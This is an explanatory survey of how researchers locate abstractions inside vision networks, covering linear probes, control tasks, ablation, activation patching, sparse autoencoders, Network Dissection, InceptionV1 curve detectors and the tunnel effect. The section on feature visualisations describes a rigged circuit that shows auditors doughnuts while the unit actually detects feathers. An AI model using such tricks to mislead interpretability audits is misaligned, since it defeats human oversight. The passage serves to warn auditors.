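# Where vision models form task-relevant abstractions, and what knowing the place is good for

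## What an abstraction is in a vision model, and how it is located

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs something such as a category, a caption, a map of distances or a next action. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, and no single number is much evidence of whether the photograph shows a dog. The network turns the grid into its output through a series of layers, each of which produces an array of numbers called activations. Somewhere in the series, the activations come to represent what the task needs, such as edges, the distance to a wall, the identity of an object or whether two shapes match.

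An internal representation of a task-relevant property, such as whether an image contains a dog, is an abstraction if it stays the same when irrelevant pixel details change. Photographing the same dog at dusk changes nearly every pixel value but should leave an abstraction of "dog" unchanged. A pixel-level copy preserves the image's appearance but doesn't make any task-relevant property easier to extract. Researchers look for the layer where abstractions appear partly to understand how these networks work, and partly because engineers might be able to monitor the activations there or edit them to change the model's behaviour.

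### Three claims about one layer

A researcher who reports that a network "represents shape at layer 6" may have shown any of three things. Shape may be *decodable* at layer 6, meaning that a simple classifier trained on the activations can recover it. The representation may *hold across changes of appearance*, so that a classifier trained on red objects also works on blue ones. Or the model may *causally use* the representation, so that altering the part of the activations that carries shape changes the model's output to match.

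A representation can easily have one of these properties without the others. The average brightness of a photograph can be decoded from the early layers of almost any network, whether or not brightness matters to the answer. A representation of shape can be stable across colours and still have no effect on the answer. A model can also use an unreliable cue. A classifier that told cows from camels by the ground under their feet would fail with a cow on a beach. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the decoding method as applied to language models, that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a classifier can find in its activations.

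### Later layers cannot add information

It is natural to picture the network as finding things out about the image as it goes along. In one exact sense it cannot. The activations of a layer are a function of the layer before, and ultimately of the pixels. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, covers every chain of this kind. If X is the image, h the activations computed from it and Y some property of the scene, then

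I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The pixels already hold all the information about Y that any layer will ever hold.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use a photograph of the savannah to show that the same information can be easier or harder to use depending on how it is represented. Whether the photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information. A hexadecimal printout of the image file contains that bit too, but a person can find it quickly enough to escape only by looking at the picture.

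What changes from layer to layer, then, is how easily some limited observer can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Pick a family V of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all linear ones. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest it achieves without seeing anything. The usable information is the difference:

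I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is restricted, computation can raise the value. For example, decrypting a message adds no ordinary mutual information, since an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked out the plain text, but it adds a great deal of usable information for someone who can't decrypt the message themselves. *Data Checklist* (2024), a later paper on testing datasets with the same measure, describes a computed feature as making existing information more usable, never as creating any.

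Forming an abstraction therefore means changing the format of the information, usually while discarding irrelevant detail. A population of neurons that discards all information about specific examples can represent only one abstract variable, as Bernardi, Benna and colleagues note in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019). A network that represented "dog" by discarding everything else about the image would have this limit. A network could instead keep several variables, each along its own direction in the activations. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found both outcomes in small simulated networks whose inputs scrambled five underlying variables. After training on a single yes-or-no task, the activations collapsed onto one dimension, which encoded the answer.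 After training on ten tasks that used the same five variables, the activations represented the variables in a largely orderly, linear way. What a network is trained to do thus affects which abstractions one should expect to find in it.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, x1 and x2, each either −1 (dark) or +1 (bright), so there are four possible images. The task is to say whether the pixels are the same or different.

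| x1 | x2 | Correct answer | Linear rule: "same" if x1 + x2 > 1 | x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | same | same | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | same | different (wrong) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | different | different | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | different | different | −1 |

A linear readout computes a weighted sum, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and outputs "same" when the result is positive. The rule in the table gets three of the four images right, and no other choice of weights does better. To get both "same" images right, w1 + w2 + b and −w1 − w2 + b must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. To get both "different" images right, w1 − w2 + b and −w1 + w2 + b must both be negative, but their sum is also 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so no weights get all four images right.

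If a layer computes the product x1·x2, the result is +1 for both "same" images and −1 for both "different" ones, so a readout that checks its sign gets all four right. The product adds no information to what the pixels contain, and it loses the distinction between a bright pair and a dark pair. That loss makes it an abstraction of sameness, because its value is the same whether the pair is bright or dark. A layer that kept x1 and x2 alongside the product would lose no information and would serve a linear readout equally well.

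Measuring usable information in bits leads to the same conclusion. If the four images are equally common, the pixels have one bit of mutual information with the answer, and so does the product. But the pixels contain no usable information for a linear predictor that outputs probabilities. By symmetry, its best strategy on raw pixels is to set both weights to zero and answer 50:50 every time. This is a little worse than the three-out-of-four rule's accuracy suggests, because that rule is confidently wrong on the fourth image. Given the product, the same predictor gets the full bit.

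A small neural network could have decoded sameness directly from the pixels, before the model had computed anything. Two hidden units with the usual rectifier, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, can compute x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2. After rectification, their sum is 2 when the pixels match and 0 when they differ. More generally, the data-processing inequality implies that a decoder that can compute anything can decode every property at least as well from the pixels as from any later layer. The question of where an abstraction forms therefore has a useful answer only relative to a decoder of limited power, which is why the decoder's capacity comes up in nearly every dispute about these experiments.

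### The networks and their training objectives

Most models in this field use one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter gives a large output wherever its pattern occurs. The output of one filter is itself a small image, called a channel, and the next layer slides its own filters across the channels. From the first layer to the last, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, begins with 224 × 224 positions and 3 colour channels and ends with 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels. It is built from blocks that each add a correction to their input (x becomes x + r(x)).

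A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares. ViT-B/16, as described in *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026), uses 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear map turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, the *patch token*. (A square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, so this step need not lose any information.) The model also gives each token a code for its position. Twelve blocks then update the tokens, and each block has two main parts. The attention part moves information between patches through several heads. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) describes how heads "read" from particular patches and "write" to others. The feedforward part works on each token separately, with a linear map, a nonlinear activation function and another linear map. Both parts add their output to the token rather than replacing it, so the token is a running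 sum, called the *residual stream*. Anything an early block adds can in principle survive to the end unless a later block cancels it. Many models also have a CLS token, which belongs to no patch and collects a summary of the whole image.

Two networks of identical design can differ a good deal in what they represent, depending on the training objective.

- Classification rewards the network for outputting the label that people gave the image.
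- Image-text matching, the method behind CLIP, rewards it for giving an image and its own caption similar vectors, and an image and someone else's caption dissimilar ones.
- Self-distillation, as in DINO and DINOv2, uses no labels: a student network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that sees a different view of the same image.
- Filling in masked patches, as in the masked autoencoder or MAE, means hiding most of the image and reconstructing the hidden pixels from the rest.
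- Next-pixel prediction treats the image as a sequence and predicts each pixel from those before it.

A classifier doesn't need the exact pixels at its last layer, but a network that outputs pixels does, so the two probably keep their abstractions in different places. Researchers often also *fine-tune* a network, training it briefly on a new task after the main training, which may move the abstractions again.

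### Linear probes

The standard tool for testing decodability is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016. One freezes the trained network, runs labelled images through it, records the activations h_k at layer k, and fits a classifier of the simplest kind to them:

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W·h_k + b).

W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only W and b, not the network. For a property with a continuous value, such as the distance from the camera to a surface, the probe is a linear regression, w·h_k + b. Fitting the softmax probe is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a false optimum. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Linear probes have some justification beyond convenience, because the final layer of a classification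 network is also a linear readout. The probe therefore measures how far the earlier layers have got towards the form that the final layer needs.

In ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, probes for those categories were wrong on 99% of validation images at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The fall was almost perfectly steady, although the training objective applies directly only to the final layer. Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a deliberately bad network they had built, which had 128 layers and a shortcut past the first half. It trained without apparent trouble, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

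Early layers can have millions of activations. A probe that used them all would need gigabytes of weights and run a serious risk of overfitting, so researchers reduce the number of activations before comparing layers. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of ResNet-50 over all positions, and for Inception v3 they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations from each layer. They concede that this random selection favours a layer with 4,000 activations over one with 426,320. Averaging over positions hides information about where things are in the image. A low probe score at an early layer can therefore result from the reduction.

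### What a probe's accuracy has to beat

A probe's score of 90% means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the probe's score on an untrained network with random weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random features spread the data out, which helps a linear classifier, so only the margin over the random network reflects learning. This comparison also accounts for some superficial cues, such as a patch's position in the image. In indoor photographs, position is a fair guide to distance because the floor in front of the camera fills the bottom of the frame.

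The trouble may also lie in the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes on ELMo, an older language model, were reading grammar out of the activations or simply learning it themselves. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one at each occurrence, and trained probes to predict it. The only way to succeed at this *control task* is to memorise which word got which label. They then defined

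selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, whose extra capacity had gone mostly into memorising. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's capacity, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing part-of-speech accuracy.

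Comparing layers gave a more troubling result for anyone trying to locate a property. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether one judges by accuracy or selectivity.

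Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser. They also reject the preference for simple probes, arguing that one should use the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information a layer holds. They are right about estimating information, but the two-pixel example shows why that is the wrong aim for locating an abstraction. Belinkov adds that later work found their proposed substitute for control tasks to be almost equivalent to the original.

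The control task is also harder to apply to images, because it depends on inputs that recur, as words do, and a patch of a photograph hardly ever recurs exactly. In the textbook version, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the experimenter assigns random labels to inputs. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new images, so the control can't distinguish a probe that can memorise arbitrary labels from one that can't. In vision, the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as each combination of shape and colour in an artificial dataset.

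Neither control tests whether the representation holds when appearance changes. To test that, researchers fit the probe under some conditions and evaluate it under others. Johnston and Fusi give the example of a readout that is trained to tell red berries from blue ones using berries of one shape, then applied unchanged to berries of another shape. The readout still works if colour and shape lie along separate directions in the activations. If the neurons each respond to particular combinations of colour and shape, a readout can learn the colours of the first set but will fail on the second. A stricter version replaces the classifier with a regression, whose predictions are thrown off by even small distortions. In a perfectly abstract representation, the score under new conditions equals the score under the old ones. Neuroscientists apply the same test to recordings from monkeys and call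 it cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder that learns to tell circles from triangles using red stimuli and must then report the shape of blue ones.

The two-pixel example shows how demanding the test can be. Suppose a linear readout is trained only on images whose left pixel is bright. In these images the right pixel alone determines the answer (bright means "same"), so the readout is perfect on raw pixels. It then gets both images with a dark left pixel wrong. A readout of the product of the two pixels gets every image right in either condition. An ordinary held-out test, with new images from the training condition, would not have revealed this difference between the two readouts.

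### Changing the activations

Decoding a property from a model's activations cannot, by itself, show that the model uses that property; showing this requires intervening on the model. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which models learned a task from data where some property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

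*Ablation* removes something and measures the effect. The thing removed may be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. It may also be a direction. Let w be a vector of length one that points along the direction a probe reads. Then

h′ = h − (h·w)w

subtracts from the activations exactly the part that lies along w. Afterwards h′·w = h·w − (h·w)(w·w) = 0, so a readout along w gets the same value for every image, and everything at right angles to w is as before. The obvious control is to remove random directions in the same way and see whether they do as much damage.

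The measurement made after an ablation matters more than the ablation formula. Suppose a layer holds three numbers, (x1, x2, x1·x2), and one model uses the third to answer "same or different", while another only reports whether the left pixel is bright. Sameness is perfectly decodable in both. Removing the third number breaks a sameness probe in both models but changes only the first model's answers. An experiment that measures only the probe's error therefore cannot tell the models apart, a limitation that Sanghavi acknowledges in his own ablation of a distance direction. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the layer still holds x1 and x2, and a later nonlinear layer could compute the product again. The first model's answers would then not change, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that sameness played no part in them.

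Experiments on language models have given mixed results on whether models use the properties that probes can decode. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a model's activations slightly in the direction given by a probe for singular and plural, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly fitting a probe and projecting out its direction, since one projection may leave the property readable along another direction. They found that removing a property that probes decoded very well did not necessarily hurt the model much.

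*Activation patching* replaces instead of removing. One runs the network on image A, and partway through swaps in some of the activations it produced on image B. If the output moves towards the answer for B, the swapped part carried something that the output depends on. The swap can cover a whole layer or only one direction:

h′ = h_A − (h_A·w)w + (h_B·w)w.

When the two-pixel model that answers from the product is run on the image (+1, +1), replacing the product with the one from (+1, −1) changes the answer to "different", although both pixels are still bright. Lepori and colleagues do the equivalent with pictures of two coloured shapes. They take an image whose shapes differ only in colour, patch in colour information from another image so that the colours match, and count the intervention as a success if the answer changes to "same". Because patching inserts values that the network produces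 on other images, it is less likely than ablation to give the later layers activations unlike any they have received before.

Interventions can also have a capacity problem. Lepori and colleagues locate the colour part of the activations with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns which part to swap by optimising for successful swaps. They note that critics have found the method too expressive when misused. Given enough freedom, it can find a swap that works but doesn't correspond to anything in the model's own computation. A successful intervention therefore needs further checks, such as whether the same swap works on images that weren't used to find it.

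Probes and patching share another limit, which Belinkov raises for probes: the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to do without that. It is a second, small network that rewrites the activations h as a list of features f and then rebuilds h from the list,

f = ReLU(E·h + b), ĥ = D·f + c,

where ReLU is the rectifier from the two-pixel example, and E, D, b and c are learned. The list is usually much longer than h, and training penalises both the error between h and ĥ and the amount of activity in f, so that each image switches on only a few features. A researcher then looks at the images that activate a given feature most strongly, gives it a name ("wheels", say), and can turn it off or up and pass the rebuilt activations on to the rest of the model. The name is a human guess from examples. The reconstruction is never exact either, and what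 it leaves out may matter to the model. Finding a feature for wheels is evidence that wheels are decodable, and the claim that the model uses them still depends on what happens when someone turns the feature off.

### Which layer is "layer 6"?

Papers number layers differently, and a discrepancy of one layer in twelve is often as large as the effect under discussion. Sanghavi counts 13 sets of activations in a 12-block transformer, with the patch tokens before the first block as layer 0, so layer 6 is the output of the sixth block. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, number the blocks from zero and give positions as percentages. Their 60% position in a 12-block model is block 6, the seventh block, whose output Sanghavi would call layer 7.

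A block number alone doesn't give an exact location, because a probe can be attached at several points inside a block. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight of them, including the outputs of the attention part, the activation function in the feedforward part, and the whole block (the residual stream, where most researchers attach their probes). Across 270 combinations of 15 vision models and 18 image datasets, the most accurate probe was at the activation function in 64.8% of cases and on the residual stream in 5.9%.

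Those percentages depend on choosing the best location after seeing the test results, which Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge by calling the resulting scores "oracle" gains. Many papers choose their "best layer" the same way with less warning. The highest of twelve noisy scores, or of ninety-six if one probes eight points in each of twelve blocks, tends to be too high. Where scores level off over several layers, which layer scores highest may depend on the sample of test images. Researchers can correct for this by picking the layer on one set of images and reporting its score on another. Where a paper has not done so, the shape of the curve across layers is better evidence than the position of its peak.

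## Convolutional networks trained to classify

The early layers of a convolutional classifier are usually said to respond to edges, later ones to textures and then to parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. Researchers developed this account between 2013 and 2024, mostly by studying networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so much of this section is historical. The account has held up fairly well as a description of which patterns activate which layers. It is less clear that single neurons are the right things to describe, or that every layer contributes to the classification.

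### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The first layer's filters act directly on pixels, so they can be viewed as small pictures. For the later layers, they built a second network that runs the first one backwards. They picked one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and passed the result back down to the pixels. At each step they put pooled values back where the maxima had been, then applied the rectifier and the layer's own filters, flipped. The output is a pattern of pixels that shows which structure in the photograph produced the activation. Because the reversal uses locations recorded from that photograph, the pattern always resembles a piece of it, and one pattern is little evidence of what else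 would activate the channel. They therefore displayed the patterns for each channel's nine strongest activations, beside the photographs they came from.

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. For one layer-5 channel, the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects in its nine photographs, which otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. Slightly shifting or rescaling a photograph changed the first layer's activations a great deal and layer 7's much less, but rotating it affected the output for most objects.

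Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded how a layer-5 channel's activity and the network's classification changed. Covering a Pomeranian's face reduced both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was hidden but a ball was visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. These are only a few illustrations, but the car clearly shows that the part of an image that strongly activates a late layer can matter less to the classification than another part.

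A smaller experiment suggests that some abstractions form at one layer and fade by a later one. It masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed (lower scores mean more consistent). At layer 5, eyes and noses scored 0.067 to 0.079, and random regions scored 0.107. At layer 7, the face parts scored 0.068 to 0.069, and random regions scored 0.073. So layer 5 encoded "left eye" similarly across dogs, but by layer 7 the difference between face parts and random regions had nearly disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers were separating breeds.

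Zeiler and Fergus also used the visualisations to improve an earlier network. They saw that its first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that its large steps across the image caused artefacts in the second layer. Shrinking the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2 improved classification.

### Counting what single units detect

Naming a channel from nine pictures leaves a lot to the eye of the person naming it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, with further labels for scenes and textures and a colour name for each pixel. They then treated every unit (a channel) as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

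1. Record the unit's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the labelled region L for a concept, summing over the dataset:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The score, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector when its best concept scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient for small objects. If M and L each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough. The threshold is much stricter for colours. With eleven colour names, an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels, so a unit that marks 0.5% of them scores at most about 0.055, even if every marked pixel has the right colour. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of pixels, such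 a unit cannot reach 0.04. The method may well undercount colour detectors in the early layers. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but left comparisons between networks stable.

Raters checked the labels on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes. They judged whether a phrase described the image patches that most strongly activated a unit.

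| Layer | Units with a description that raters accepted | Human label accepted by second raters | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The percentages in the last two columns cover only the units in the first column. Colour and texture concepts dominated conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors appeared in conv5, which agrees with the projections of Zeiler and Fergus. The same progression apparently did not occur over training time, since object and part detectors emerged in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps without having been texture detectors first.

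The training objective also made a difference. In the same architecture, training on scenes produced the largest number of distinct detectors, and training without human labels produced many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether any direction in the activations would match a concept about as often as a single unit does. They used a rotation to replace conv5's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, and the network would then classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a mixture was 80% lower than the number that had matched a unit. Single units are therefore much better places to look for concepts than random directions.

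### A curve detector and the neurons that feed it

InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine modules, each of which applies filters of several sizes in parallel. In the second module, mixed3b (the fifth of these twelve stages), ten neurons respond to curves of different orientations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying these ten neurons, partly because curves are easy to draw and partly because so few layers separate the neurons from the pixels.

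Neuron 379 was active at about 11% of image positions. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly contained clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and he could see no curve in many of those patches. When each activation is weighted by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers suspect that much of the rest consists of faint curves he missed, along with some misfires.

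Drawn curves give a cleaner test, since the experimenter can vary one property at a time. Simple arcs with the right orientation raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. The neurons still responded when the colour or brightness changed, and across a wide range of radii. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corner was rounded into an arc. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so the representation is robust to only some irrelevant details.

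The network builds these detectors over several layers. Small curve detectors appear in the third convolutional layer and larger ones in the first module, mixed3a. Both also respond weakly to curves that bend the opposite way, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. In the next module, mixed4a, curve-like neurons are better described by the objects they respond to. One, for example, responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

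Before the rectifier, a mixed3b neuron's value is a weighted sum of mixed3a's activations plus a constant, so the weights show what each earlier neuron contributes. *Zoom In* (2020), an introductory essay on reading algorithms from weights, gives the rule for curve detectors: earlier detectors of similar orientation excite the later one at points along its arc, and detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. In an invented example, the later neuron has a constant of −2 and receives input at three points, each with a weight of +1 from the matching detector and −1 from the opposite detector.

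- A full arc activates all three matching detectors, giving 3 − 2 = 1, and the neuron fires.
- A fragment that covers one point gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the rectifier sets to zero.
- An arc that bends the other way gives −3 − 2 = −5. If each matching detector echoes with strength 0.2, the sum is −4.4, still far from firing.

Inhibition of this kind would explain why the echoes disappear. If the rule is correct, someone should also be able to write weights by hand that do the same job. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. Their artificial curve neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but were not robust to colours and textures. This is better evidence for the rule than a plausible description would be, because a mistaken account of the algorithm could easily have produced neurons that did not respond to curves.

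### Curves that no neuron detects

The ten neurons leave gaps, two of them large, in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five stages. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as input neurons. Some features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations where no single neuron did.

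So the network already represented those curves, as combinations of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature uses several neurons and each neuron serves several features. One double-curve neuron, number 359 in mixed3b, split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained new autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity, the feature for both curves shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

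This is compatible with the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues, which showed that neurons match concepts better than random directions do. Gorton's result shows that directions chosen by a sparse autoencoder can do better still. The difference matters for interventions, because switching off neuron 359 would damage two curve features at once and might remove neither, since other neurons carry part of each.

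Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count. She tested what activates the features, but not how switching one off affects the classification. She had trained the mixed3b autoencoder on a single branch, expecting most features to stay within one. An autoencoder trained on all branches together showed that even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch, so the single-branch version missed some features. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), includes examples of superposition across layers, which would make even a whole layer too small a unit for some features. An overall picture of InceptionV1 will need automated interpretation, according to the same paper.

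### Whether to trust feature visualisations

Much of the popular evidence for the hierarchy consists of feature visualisations, which are images made by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

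They first rigged a network. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers, D one that responds to doughnuts, and E a small added classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualisations in progress. With a large constant k, they wired up

B = ReLU(D − k·E), C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E)), A = B + C.

On a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero, so A copies the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, which forces C to zero, so the optimiser produces a doughnut. Rigging the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone who supplies a model could therefore deceive an auditor who relies on visualisations of it.

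Ordinary networks have no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for them. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers of an unmodified InceptionV1, the activations for a class's visualisations were about as similar to those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. They tested visualisations of last-layer units, whose correct meaning is known, so the result doesn't directly cover a curve neuron at the fifth stage.

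Geirhos and colleagues also give a more general mathematical argument that knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses puts almost no limit on its response to other images. For any method that predicts responses from these two extremes, there is a neural network with the same extremes on which the method does no better, in the worst case, than always guessing the midpoint. Visualisations therefore can't be guaranteed to be informative about black-box networks, but they may still be informative about the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore and using other methods to confirm.

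This affects the older findings to different degrees. Zeiler and Fergus's projections start from real photographs, and Network Dissection uses labelled ones, so neither depends on optimised images. The evidence on curve neurons from hand labels, drawn arcs and hand-built weights doesn't depend on them either, but Cammarata and colleagues also cited feature visualisation as evidence that curves themselves cause the neurons to fire. The drawn arcs are better evidence for that claim.

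Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualised channels in MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, convolutional designs from 2016 and 2017. In MobileNet, they found edges and fine textures in blocks 1 to 3, grids and honeycombs in blocks 5 to 8, and patterns resembling fur, eyes and flowers in blocks 9 to 12. This sequence matches the earlier account of older networks, but the evidence is weaker because it comes only from optimised images.

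### Where the classes become separable

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to predict the class from each layer's output and found that many layers hardly improved the probes' accuracy. They call the early layers, where probe accuracy rises, the extractor, and the remaining layers the tunnel. They tested two convolutional designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and a fully connected network (MLP) on small photographs from ten or a hundred classes. The table gives the layer at which a probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

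| Network | Dataset (classes) | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 (10) | layer 4 (31%) | layer 5 (38%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 (10) | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100) | layer 8 (42%) | layer 8 (42%) |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 (10) | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 (10) | layer 20 (59%) | layer 29 (85%) |
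| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 (100) | layer 29 (85%) | layer 30 (88%) |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 (10) | layer 17 (50%) | layer 17 (50%) |

The split is sharp in VGG-19. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% shifts the split by nine layers, and other runs of the same experiments differ by a layer or two, so the layer where classes become separable is only approximate in that network.

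Adding layers to the MLP lengthened the tunnel but didn't change the length of the extractor. More classes lengthened the extractor. In ResNet-34, it took up 9 layers for three of CINIC-10's classes and 17 for all ten. More images per class made little difference. Widening the layers shortened the extractor slightly in VGG networks, from 8 layers to 7, but had no consistent effect in ResNet-34.

Inside the tunnel, the activations collapse onto fewer and fewer dimensions. In VGG-19 and the MLP, the number of dimensions falls to about the number of classes. Images of the same class cluster together, and the classes move apart. This compression reduces accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, as a later section discusses. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, also discards low-level detail in its late layers, as the section on models trained to predict pixels describes.

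When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, accuracy fell substantially. But what the tunnel learns does not seem to depend on which classes it is trained on. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, and combined the extractor from each stage with the tunnel from the other. On the first task, the first extractor scored 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the later one, while the later extractor scored only 50.7% with the first tunnel. Exchanging tunnels worked because both tasks had five classes; a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more. Shorter networks trained from scratch performed about as well as the full VGG-19, provided they were no shorter than its extractor.

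None of these experiments used more than 100 classes. Alain and Bengio's probes of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, showed no plateau. This would be expected if more classes lengthen the extractor, and it suggests that a network of ordinary size trained on ImageNet may have little or no tunnel.

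## A vision transformer trained to classify: edges, distance and categories

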